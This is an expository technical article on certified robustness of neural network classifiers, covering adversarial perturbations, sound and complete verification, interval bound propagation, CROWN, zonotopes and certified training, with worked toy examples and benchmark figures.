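# Certified robustness for neural networks: interval bound propagation, randomised smoothing and multi-step latent rollouts

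## What a robustness certificate promises

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee about how a neural network behaves when its input changes slightly. For an image classifier, it usually guarantees that the predicted class stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Interval bound propagation computes such a guarantee by passing ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. Randomised smoothing does so by classifying many noisy copies of the input and taking a majority vote. Researchers developed both methods for networks that run once per input. An agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings runs the same network many times on its own predictions, and guarantees are much harder to obtain in that setting.

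### Why surviving attacks is not enough

Interest in certificates grew out of a weakness in image classifiers that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change to an image that most increased the network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible change was enough to produce a wrong label. The same change could also make a second network, trained on a different part of the data, mislabel the image, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. A small change chosen to cause an error is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats a common illustration in which two pictures of a panda look identical to a person, but the network labels only one correctly.

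Adversarial examples are cheap to make. The fast gradient sign method, introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), adds to the input x the vector

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J is the training loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. Every input coordinate moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and one backward pass through the network gives all the directions at once. A maxout network, a type of classifier of the time, misclassified 89.4% of the examples made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in many small steps, pulling the input back into the allowed range after each one, and often restarts from several random points. Adversarial training, which feeds the examples that PGD finds back into training, produces networks that are far harder to attack.

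But PGD is a search, so it can miss adversarial examples that exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a handwritten eight in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran PGD for 200 steps with 10 random restarts against a small convolutional network, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network correctly classified the worst image PGD found as an eight, but an exhaustive search within the same limit found an image that it classified as a two. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, notes that stronger attacks have broken many defences that withstood earlier ones.

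A network's accuracy under attack can be much higher than the accuracy a verifier can prove. For *CTBENCH* (2025), Mao, Balauca and Vechev adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network kept 72.41% accuracy under a strong set of attacks. A leading verifier then spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten test images and could not prove the network robust on any of them, so the benchmark lists its certified accuracy as roughly zero. The network may well be robust on most of those images, but surviving the attacks does not prove it, and the verifier ran out of time.

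### What the guarantee covers

Let f be a classifier that turns an input x into a list of scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores are usually called logits. The classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x′) = argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x).

In words, no input within distance ε of x receives a different label. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, use a slightly stricter version, common in benchmarks, in which the label must also be the correct one, y. The whole question then comes down to the sign of one number, the smallest margin

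min over x′ of min over i ≠ y of [f_y(x′) − fᵢ(x′)].

An attack can supply only an upper bound on this minimum, as any particular x′ does. A certificate needs a lower bound above zero. That bound does not have to be accurate, so rough, fast methods are sometimes enough.

The perturbation set is the set of changed inputs that the guarantee covers, here a ball around x. Its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. An ℓ∞ ball is a box because the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, which gives a round ball. Much of the literature uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Image files store brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1, so this radius lets each colour value of each pixel move up or down by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

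A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and all of them may change at once. Counting whole levels only, each value has up to 17 allowed settings, so the box holds up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. Its corners lie at a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 from the centre. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 allows quite different changes: a single colour value may shift by half the full range, or all 3,072 may shift by a little over two levels each. A certificate in one norm therefore converts poorly into the other. Certificates can also cover other kinds of perturbation. Li, for instance, reports certifying 70.0% of test images from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, against any brightness change within 40% in either direction.

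Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness at the stated radius. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that radius, and it depends on the verifier as well as the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports a typical case. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with certification in mind, has a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of the images, so the network's true worst-case accuracy on this test set lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy among the networks in the same comparison is 35.49%.

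### Soundness, completeness and the cost of an exact answer

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier can return "unknown" for a property that holds.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The first unit computes a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), the second computes b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), and the output is y = −a − b. The task is to prove that y is always greater than −5. Simple interval arithmetic puts both a and b between 0 and 4, which proves only that y is at least −8. This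 bound is correct but too loose for the task, because interval arithmetic allows a and b to both be 4, when in fact one of them is always zero.

Splitting the problem in two recovers the lost precision. Where x₁ + x₂ is positive, b is zero and y is at least −4; where it is negative, a is zero and y is also at least −4. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. Branch and bound is a general algorithm based on this idea. It keeps a list of subproblems, starting with the original one, and computes a lower bound on the margin for each. If the bound is positive, the subproblem contains no counterexample and the algorithm drops it. Otherwise, it splits the subproblem, either by halving the range of one input or by fixing one ReLU as on or off. The search ends with a proof when the list is empty, or with a counterexample as soon as some concrete input breaks the property. *Solving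 Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that the bounds become more precise on each part of a split, which is how an incomplete bounding method becomes a complete verifier. Halving input ranges works well with a handful of inputs, but Bunel and colleagues found that splitting on ReLUs works better for images.

Exact verification can take a long time because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed this out in *Reluplex*, where the small aircraft-collision networks they studied have 300 ReLUs each. They also stated that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm can find one in every case without the running time growing explosively with network size. Their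 proof had gaps; for example, it did not show that a counterexample can always be written compactly enough to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof and showed that the problem stays hard in the worst case even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

Verification is easier in practice than in the worst case, because many ReLUs stay on or off across the whole perturbation set and never need splitting. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It runs branch and bound on GPUs and computes its bounds by linear relaxation, which bounds each unit by linear functions of earlier ones and so keeps some of the dependencies between units that interval bounds lose. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two developers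 built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

A verifier based on a sound method can still report false proofs if its software has bugs. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in one benchmark, but the results were later found to be wrong because of a fault in its use of an outside solver. No other tool had found a counterexample to contradict them. To catch such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs while behaving robustly nearly everywhere else, then kept only the planted errors that strong attacks failed to find. The 206 remaining counterexamples exposed bugs in three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

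Proofs of soundness generally assume exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds at every step, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such features of their environment and change their behaviour in response. These networks could mislead every verifier tested. They were deliberately malicious, so the result is little evidence of how often rounding invalidates an ordinary certificate, but it does show that a certificate strictly applies only to the network as computed in exact arithmetic.

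A much simpler kind of certificate uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose the vector of logits has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, and the top logit exceeds the runner-up by m. A perturbation of length r changes the difference between any two logits by at most √2 · L · r, so the prediction cannot change while r is below m / (√2 · L). Finding a good value for L is difficult. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers always gives a valid upper bound, but it is often loose. For the toy network above, the product is 2√2, twice the true constant of √2. The network outputs 0 at the centre of the square, so the true constant gives a lower bound of −4, which is the exact minimum. The product gives −8, no better than interval bounds.

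### Guarantees that hold with high probability

The certificates described so far are deterministic, so they are true if the verifier is sound. Randomised smoothing gives a weaker assurance because it estimates the outcome of a vote from a finite number of noisy samples, and an unlucky sample can make the estimate wrong. Li's definition of certification covers both kinds. A probabilistic certifier may issue a false certificate with probability at most α, a small number fixed in advance.

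In randomised smoothing, the probability 1 − α refers to the certifier's own sampling, not to the fraction of perturbations that are harmless. When the sampling gives a valid bound, the guarantee covers every perturbation in the ball, including the worst one an adversary could pick, just as a deterministic guarantee does. Errors still add up over many inputs, so with α = 0.001, a run over 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

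### Models that predict their own next input

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions. Many world models make these predictions in a compressed space. An encoder e maps an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, to a vector zₜ = e(oₜ), called the latent state. A transition model g then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action aₜ, so that ẑₜ₊₁ = g(zₜ, aₜ). Feeding ẑₜ₊₁ back into g with the next action gives ẑₜ₊₂. A rollout is a chain of such predictions, which an agent can use to compare plans without acting on them. The best-known transition model in Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning agents, is the recurrent state-space model, whose latent state combines a deterministic memory with a randomly sampled part. Joint-embedding models learn by predicting the encoder's representation of a future observation,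 without reconstructing its pixels. In either design, a small change to the first camera image passes through the encoder once and then through the transition model at every step, so a certificate for a single pass does not cover the rest of the rollout.

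## How interval bound propagation bounds a network's output

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the range of each input coordinate under the allowed perturbations and computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. Each range contains every value the unit can take, and may also contain values that never occur. The ranges for one layer form a box with sides parallel to the axes.

### Two rules for passing a box through a layer

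A box has a centre μ and a radius r, which lists half the width of each side. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an input x, the centre is x and every entry of r is ε. Fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine, meaning that they multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a vector b. The box that comes out of an affine layer has

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. The centre goes through the layer as an ordinary input would. The radius rule covers the worst case: if incoming unit j can move by rⱼ, it can shift outgoing unit i by up to |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ, and all of these shifts may point in the same direction.

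The activation functions ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never decrease as their input grows, so applying one of them to the two ends of an input range gives the two ends of the output range.

An equivalent version of the affine rule works directly with lower and upper bounds. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, computes the lower bound of a unit by multiplying its positive weights by the lower bounds of the previous layer and its negative weights by the upper bounds. Gowal and colleagues prefer centres and radii for affine layers because this form takes two matrix multiplications instead of four. Bounding the whole network then takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

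Here is a small example. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The input is centred at (1, 0) and ε is 0.1, so x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ both have centre 1 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Both therefore lie in [0.8, 1.2], and ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output has centre 2 and radius 0.4, so IBP bounds y within [1.6, 2.4].

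The true range is half as wide. Both ReLUs are on throughout the box, so y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which lies in [1.8, 2.2]. So y is always at least 1.7, but IBP cannot prove it.

### Why the box is too large

The ranges for h₁ and h₂ are each exact. The error comes from treating them as independent when both depend on the same inputs. h₁ equals 0.8 only when x₂ is −0.1, and h₂ equals 0.8 only when x₂ is 0.1, so the two units cannot reach their minimum together, as the IBP bound of 1.6 would require. The possible pairs (h₁, h₂) form a diamond with corners at (0.8, 1), (1, 0.8), (1.2, 1) and (1, 1.2), but IBP uses the box around it, which has twice the area.

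The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls intervals "non-relational" for this reason, and gives an even simpler example. A network that adds x to −x always outputs zero, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an output range of [−1, 1]. In a deep network, each layer starts from the previous layer's oversized box, so the excess tends to grow with depth. A related problem, the wrapping effect, appears when a dynamics model repeats this enclosure at every time step.

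Branch and bound can prove the statement, but only by splitting x₂, because the looseness in this network's IBP bound comes entirely from that input. Splitting the example's input box at x₂ = 0 gives two smaller boxes, and IBP proves that y is at least 1.7 on each. Splitting at x₁ = 1 does not help, because the half with smaller x₁ still has a lower bound of 1.6.

### From output bounds to a certificate

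For a classifier, the simplest way to use the output ranges is to subtract the highest possible logit of each other class i from the lowest possible logit of the correct class y. The smallest of these differences is a lower bound on the margin, so a positive value certifies the input. Recent work on training still uses this worst-case logit difference, including *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

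Comparing the logits' ranges separately ignores the hidden units they share. Suppose, in the example, that the correct class has logit h₁ + h₂ and its only rival has logit h₁ + 0.5. Their ranges, [1.6, 2.4] and [1.3, 1.7], overlap, so comparing them doesn't show whether the label can change. But h₁ cancels when we subtract the rival's logit from the correct one. The difference is h₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.3, so the label cannot change.

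Gowal and colleagues build this cancellation into IBP. The last layer is usually linear, so the difference between two logits is itself a linear function of the last hidden layer h:

f_y − fᵢ = (w_y − wᵢ) · h + b_y − bᵢ,

where w_y and wᵢ are the two rows of the last weight matrix. They skip the separate logit ranges and apply the affine rule to this difference directly. The radius then depends on |w_y − wᵢ|, which is never larger than the |w_y| + |wᵢ| that results from treating the logits separately. This step, known as eliding the last layer, always gives a bound at least as good, at almost no extra cost. It does not recover relations lost in earlier layers.

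Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that IBP also works for other norms with a change to the first layer only. For an ℓ2 ball, the radius of a first-layer unit is ε times the Euclidean length of its row of weights. In the example, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 gives h₁ and h₂ a radius of about 0.141 each, and IBP proves that y is at least 1.717. The ball leaves out the corners of the original input box, where h₁ and h₂ reach their minima.

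### CROWN: linear bounds traced back to the input

Linear relaxation, the bounding method in α,β-CROWN, lets shared terms cancel before substituting any ranges. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, a widely used version of the method.

CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each ReLU with a linear bound, and substitutes the previous affine layer. It repeats this until only the inputs remain. In the example, both ReLUs are always on and need no approximation, so substitution turns h₁ + h₂ into 2x₁. CROWN uses the range of x₁ only at this point, which gives the exact answer, [1.8, 2.2]. The result is also exact for any other network in which each ReLU is either always on or always off across the perturbation set.

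In general, the substitution ends with a linear lower bound A · x + c. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is

A · x₀ + c − ε‖A‖₁,

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of A takes its place.

Approximation is necessary when a ReLU may be on or off. Let its input z range from l to u, with l negative and u positive. On a graph of the output h against z, the ReLU is a bent line that is flat up to zero and then rises. CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

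h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) and h ≥ a·z, with a between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent line. For the lower line, CROWN chooses a = 1 if u is at least |l| and a = 0 otherwise, whichever leaves less area between the lines. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the same slope. On two networks that were large for 2018, the adaptive choice increased the average certified radius by 19% to 26%.

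With l = −1 and u = 3, for instance, the upper line runs from (−1, 0) to (3, 3), and the lower line is h = z. The area between them is 2, while IBP's box has an area of 12. The smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph is a triangle with an area of 1.5, bounded below by both h = 0 and h = z. Keeping both lower lines is more precise, but the verifier has to solve a linear program to find each bound.

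To compute a lower bound on the output, CROWN uses the lower line for units with a positive coefficient and the upper line for units with a negative one. In the toy problem described earlier, y = −a − b, and interval bounds gave only y ≥ −8. The inputs to a and b are z and −z, where z lies between −4 and 4. Both coefficients are negative, so CROWN uses the upper lines, z/2 + 2 and −z/2 + 2, which add up to 4. This proves that y is at least −4, the exact minimum, without splitting the problem.

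### Zonotopes: shared sources of variation

A zonotope keeps relations between units by writing them all in terms of the same variables, called generators, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. In the example, x₁ = 1 + 0.1s₁ and x₂ = 0.1s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are generators. The first layer gives

h₁ = 1 + 0.1s₁ + 0.1s₂ and h₂ = 1 + 0.1s₁ − 0.1s₂.

Adding them cancels s₂ and leaves y = 2 + 0.2s₁, which again has the exact range [1.8, 2.2]. The two original expressions describe the diamond that IBP had to enclose in a box. A zonotope loses no precision in an affine layer, because the layer only transforms its centre and generator coefficients.

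ReLUs that may be on or off reduce precision. A standard method, covered in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, encloses the ReLU's bent line in a parallelogram whose top and bottom have slope λ = u/(u − l). The output becomes λz plus an error term with a new generator. Each uncertain ReLU adds a generator, so the description grows as it moves through the network, and practical tools sometimes drop generators to save time. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses the same basic construction for the harder problem of robustness across many inputs at once.

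Even a zonotope has to cover both sides of an uncertain ReLU with one shape. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives an example in which neither intervals nor a single zonotope can prove a robustness property, but two zonotopes, one for each side of a ReLU, can. Branch and bound uses the same case-splitting.

CROWN and zonotopes are not always tighter than IBP. Moving the centre of the two-unit example to (0.5, 0) and increasing ε to 1 makes both ReLUs uncertain, because their inputs range from −1.5 to 2.5. The table compares the resulting bounds on y.

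| Two-unit example | True range | IBP | CROWN | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (1, 0), ε = 0.1 | [1.8, 2.2] | [1.6, 2.4] | [1.8, 2.2] | [1.8, 2.2] |
| Centre (0.5, 0), ε = 1 | [0, 3] | [0, 5] | [−1, 3.75] | [−0.625, 3.75] |

In the second case, CROWN and the zonotope give better upper bounds than IBP but worse lower bounds. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, and IBP never gives it a negative lower bound because IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the range. The sloping lower lines of the other two methods pass below zero. All the bounds are sound, so a verifier can combine the best lower bound with the best upper bound and conclude that y lies in [0, 3.75].

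Zhang, Chen and colleagues used IBP to train a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the network's certified accuracy was 89.32% with IBP and only 34.74% with CROWN. Training had adapted the network to IBP's bounds, so the comparison does not carry over to ordinary networks, where IBP is usually much looser than CROWN.

### What the extra precision costs

CROWN needs the range of each ReLU's input before it can draw the lines for that ReLU. It finds these ranges by treating each hidden layer as the output and tracing it back to the input. For a network with m layers of n units, this takes on the order of m²n³ operations, compared with mn² for a forward pass, so the overhead grows in proportion to mn. The hybrid CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden ranges and traces back only from the final outputs. Its backward pass takes roughly as much computation as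 one forward pass per class.

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, timed two of these methods on one A100 GPU: DeepPoly, a linear relaxation closely related to CROWN, and DeepZ, which uses zonotopes. Their tool, Scepter, prepares a specialised program for each network architecture in advance. The table gives Scepter's running time per image.

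| Network | Units | IBP | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 0.06 ms | 0.10 ms | 0.74 ms | 1.3 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,080 | 79 ms | 86 ms | 20.7 s | 8.0 s |
| ResNet50 | 2.9 million | 129 ms | 156 ms | not completed | 190 s |
| VGG-16 | 13.6 million | 2.4 s | 2.4 s | not completed | 909 s |

DeepPoly takes about 20 times as long as IBP on the small network and nearly 1,500 times as long on ResNet50. Even so, this implementation finishes on the two largest networks, which none of the earlier DeepPoly tools in the comparison did on either one. CROWN-IBP takes only slightly longer than IBP on every network, but it starts from looser hidden-layer ranges than DeepPoly does.

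A verifier that computes bounds faster can also prove more properties, because it has time to split the input into more pieces. Singh and colleagues tested this on 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. With the same DeepPoly analysis and the same splitting procedure, Scepter proved or refuted all 80 within 19 seconds each, while an established library, auto_LiRPA, settled 12 within its limit of 25 seconds. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million pieces per second.

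### Roots in numerical analysis and program verification

IBP uses interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore developed in the 1960s to track errors in computer calculations, including rounding errors. If a program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, the resulting interval contains the exact answer. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) defines interval analysis for networks that themselves compute with rounded numbers. Its bounds are sound for the rounded network, which addresses part of the gap between proofs that assume exact arithmetic and deployed software, but the deployed network must still perform its operations as the analysis assumes.

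Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the more general framework, abstract interpretation, in 1977. It proves facts about every possible run of a program by replacing the exact set of values the program could produce with a simpler set that contains them all. Each step of the program has a matching operation on these simpler sets, and if every operation is sound, the whole chain is sound. Boxes, zonotopes and general polyhedra are different choices of simple set. AI², a system Gehr and colleagues presented in 2018, applied all three to neural networks.

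In the same year, Mirman and colleagues made this kind of analysis part of training. Computing the bounds mostly involves matrix multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust the weights to tighten the bounds. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) built on their framework with a hybrid zonotope that is more precise than a box. Mirman and colleagues had tried simple sets including the plain box, and Gowal and colleagues returned to the box under the name interval bound propagation, with a different training loss and the merged last layer.

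## Training networks whose interval bounds are tight

Interval bound propagation certifies very little on a network with standard training, but it can come close to an exact verifier on a network trained for it. Certified training produces such networks by including the computed worst-case bounds in the training loss, but this lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Most of this research uses CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 91.27% after standard training and about 80% after certified training at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

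### Why ordinary training leaves the bounds loose

The radius rule for an affine layer, r′ = |W| r, adds up the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative weights never cancel. Suppose each unit has 500 inputs and random weights with standard deviation √(2/500), or about 0.063. This is a common starting point for ReLU networks because it keeps typical signals about the same size from layer to layer. The average absolute weight is about 0.05, so a box with radius r on every side comes out with radius about 25r. A ReLU halves that if the range is centred on zero, so each layer makes the box about 12.6 times as wide, and three layers make it about 2,000 times as wide. Standard training improves predictions but does not shrink these sums.

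Training a network on its interval bounds tightens them. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with IBP, then certified them once with IBP alone and once with a solver that is exact unless it runs out of time.

| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Certified by IBP | Certified by the solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
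| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |

IBP misses about six percentage points at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and less than one point elsewhere. The trained networks also had very sparse first-layer filters, which led Gowal and colleagues to suggest that IBP training strongly limits what a network of a given size can learn.

### The loss and its schedules

Gowal and colleagues train on a weighted sum of two losses:

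L = κ · L_fit + (1 − κ) · L_spec.

L_fit is the usual cross-entropy loss on the unperturbed input. L_spec is the cross-entropy loss on a worst-case set of logits, in which the correct class takes its lower IBP bound and every other class takes its upper bound. Cross-entropy rises when the correct class's logit falls or another class's logit rises, so L_spec is at least as large as the loss on any input in the perturbation set. If L_spec is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the correct class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound, and IBP certifies the input.

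In the earlier two-unit example, the logits h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + 0.5 differ by 0.5 at the centre of the box and by at least 0.3 everywhere in it. This gives L_fit = ln(1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.474 and L_spec = ln(1 + e^−0.3) ≈ 0.554. Training can lower L_spec by increasing the difference at the centre or by narrowing its range over the box.

Training at the full radius from the start fails. On MNIST with a radius of 0.4, no network trained this way exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is what a classifier gets by always answering "1". Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0, where L_spec equals L_fit, and raise ε linearly. Over the same steps they lower κ from 1 to either 0.5 or 0, keeping whichever final value gives the better result. On CIFAR-10, training begins with 5,000 steps on the ordinary loss. Both ε and κ then change over 50,000 steps and stay fixed for the last 45,000. The final training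 radius is 10% larger than the radius they want to certify.

IBP adds a modest amount of training time. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. An earlier certified training method with a tighter relaxation took two minutes.

### Better starting weights and tighter final bounds

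In 2021, Shi and colleagues made IBP training faster and more stable with three changes. As Mao and colleagues explain, the first is to rescale the initial weights so that the bounds grow at a constant rate through the network. In the example with 500 connections, the box would keep its width if the average absolute weight were 0.004 instead of 0.05. The second is to add a regularisation term that controls which ReLUs are on, off or uncertain. The third is to place batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using statistics from the current batch of images, before every ReLU. Later IBP-based methods have adopted all three changes.

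CROWN-IBP training computes L_spec from the hybrid CROWN-IBP bounds instead of plain IBP bounds. In the original version, training starts with the hybrid bounds and moves gradually to plain IBP as ε rises. Loss fusion, a later refinement, bounds the loss directly, without bounding each logit difference first, so the computation needed for the bounds no longer grows with the number of classes.

### Training on unsound losses

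IBP and CROWN-IBP both train on a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss. This bound is too high, so training penalises the network for errors that no allowed input can cause, which lowers clean accuracy. Adversarial training uses an attack, which gives only a lower bound on that loss. SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP combine attacks with interval bounds to estimate the loss more accurately, though the estimate may be too high or too low.

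SABR runs a PGD attack and then applies IBP to a small box around the point the attack finds. The box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and lies entirely inside the original perturbation set. In the two-unit example with output y = h₁ + h₂ and ε = 0.1, the true minimum of y is 1.8 and IBP's lower bound is 1.6. An attack from the centre moves x₁ down to 0.9. With λ = 0.2, SABR uses a box of radius 0.02 centred at (0.92, 0), and IBP on that box gives 1.76. This is a valid lower bound for the whole set in this example, but that isn't guaranteed in general, because an attack on a real network can miss the worst region. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the output box of every ReLU by a constant factor.

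TAPS splits the network in two. It applies IBP to the first part, which gives a box of hidden values, and then runs PGD inside that box to attack the second part. IBP's overestimate and PGD's underestimate partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each class, because certification needs a bound on every logit difference. The STAPS variant starts from SABR's small box instead of the full perturbation set.

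MTL-IBP simply adds the two losses:

L = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP.

This is adversarial training at α = 0 and IBP training at α = 1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) calls a loss expressive if one parameter moves it continuously from the attack loss up to the IBP loss. SABR's loss is also expressive, with the size of the small box as the parameter.

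A low value of any of these unsound losses does not prove that a network is robust. After training, a sound verifier has to check the network over the full perturbation set. The resulting certificate is as valid as one for a network trained with IBP, but it usually takes more computation to obtain. For one MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 51.35% with fast incomplete methods and 63.24% with branch and bound, according to figures collected by Kaulen and colleagues.

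### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that CROWN and zonotopes train worse networks than IBP, even though both usually give much tighter bounds on ordinary networks. They trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with each of five relaxations at a radius of 0.3, and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The tightness score in the table is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius for an ordinarily trained network, so higher means tighter.

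| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the move to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (zonotopes) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) certified every network with the same complete verifier. IBP training still performed better on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the choice of verifier does not explain its advantage.

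Tightness itself cannot be the cause either. hBox handles affine layers exactly and uses boxes only for uncertain ReLUs, so it certifies every input that IBP certifies on the same network. The highest certified accuracy achievable with hBox is therefore at least as high as with IBP. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient descent fails to find the good networks, and they identify two reasons.

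One problem is that some relaxations make the loss jump as the weights change. Take a single unit with output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the weight being trained. When w is just below 0, CROWN uses a flat line as the lower bound for the ReLU, so the lower bound on the output is 1. When w is just above 0, it uses a sloping line, and the bound on the output drops to about 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. The hBox bounds also jump where a ReLU changes from uncertain to always on. The bounds from IBP and DeepZ are continuous.

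The other reason is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) of each uncertain ReLU depends on the weights, and these slopes multiply from layer to layer. The bounds become ratios of polynomials, whose degree has an upper limit of 18 million in a network with four affine layers of 100 units. Jovanović and colleagues also plotted the loss for real networks and found many local optima where gradient descent can get stuck. Lee and colleagues proposed a related explanation in 2021, based on how smooth the loss is, but their theory assumes a continuous loss, so it does not cover CROWN or hBox.

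Repairing the relaxations has not worked so far. Jovanović and colleagues tested a range of modified versions, and none beat IBP. Removing CROWN's jumps, for example, made its bounds much looser.

Balauca and colleagues kept the tight relaxation and smoothed the loss by averaging it over many slight variations of the current weights, drawn from a normal distribution. This average has no jumps, even when the original loss does. A version that estimates the gradient from loss values alone raised the certified accuracy of DeepPoly training on a small CIFAR-10 network from 36.72% to 38.95% at 2/255, above the 37.69% of ordinary IBP training. It did not help at 8/255, where smoothed DeepPoly training reached 22.19%, against 25.72% for IBP.

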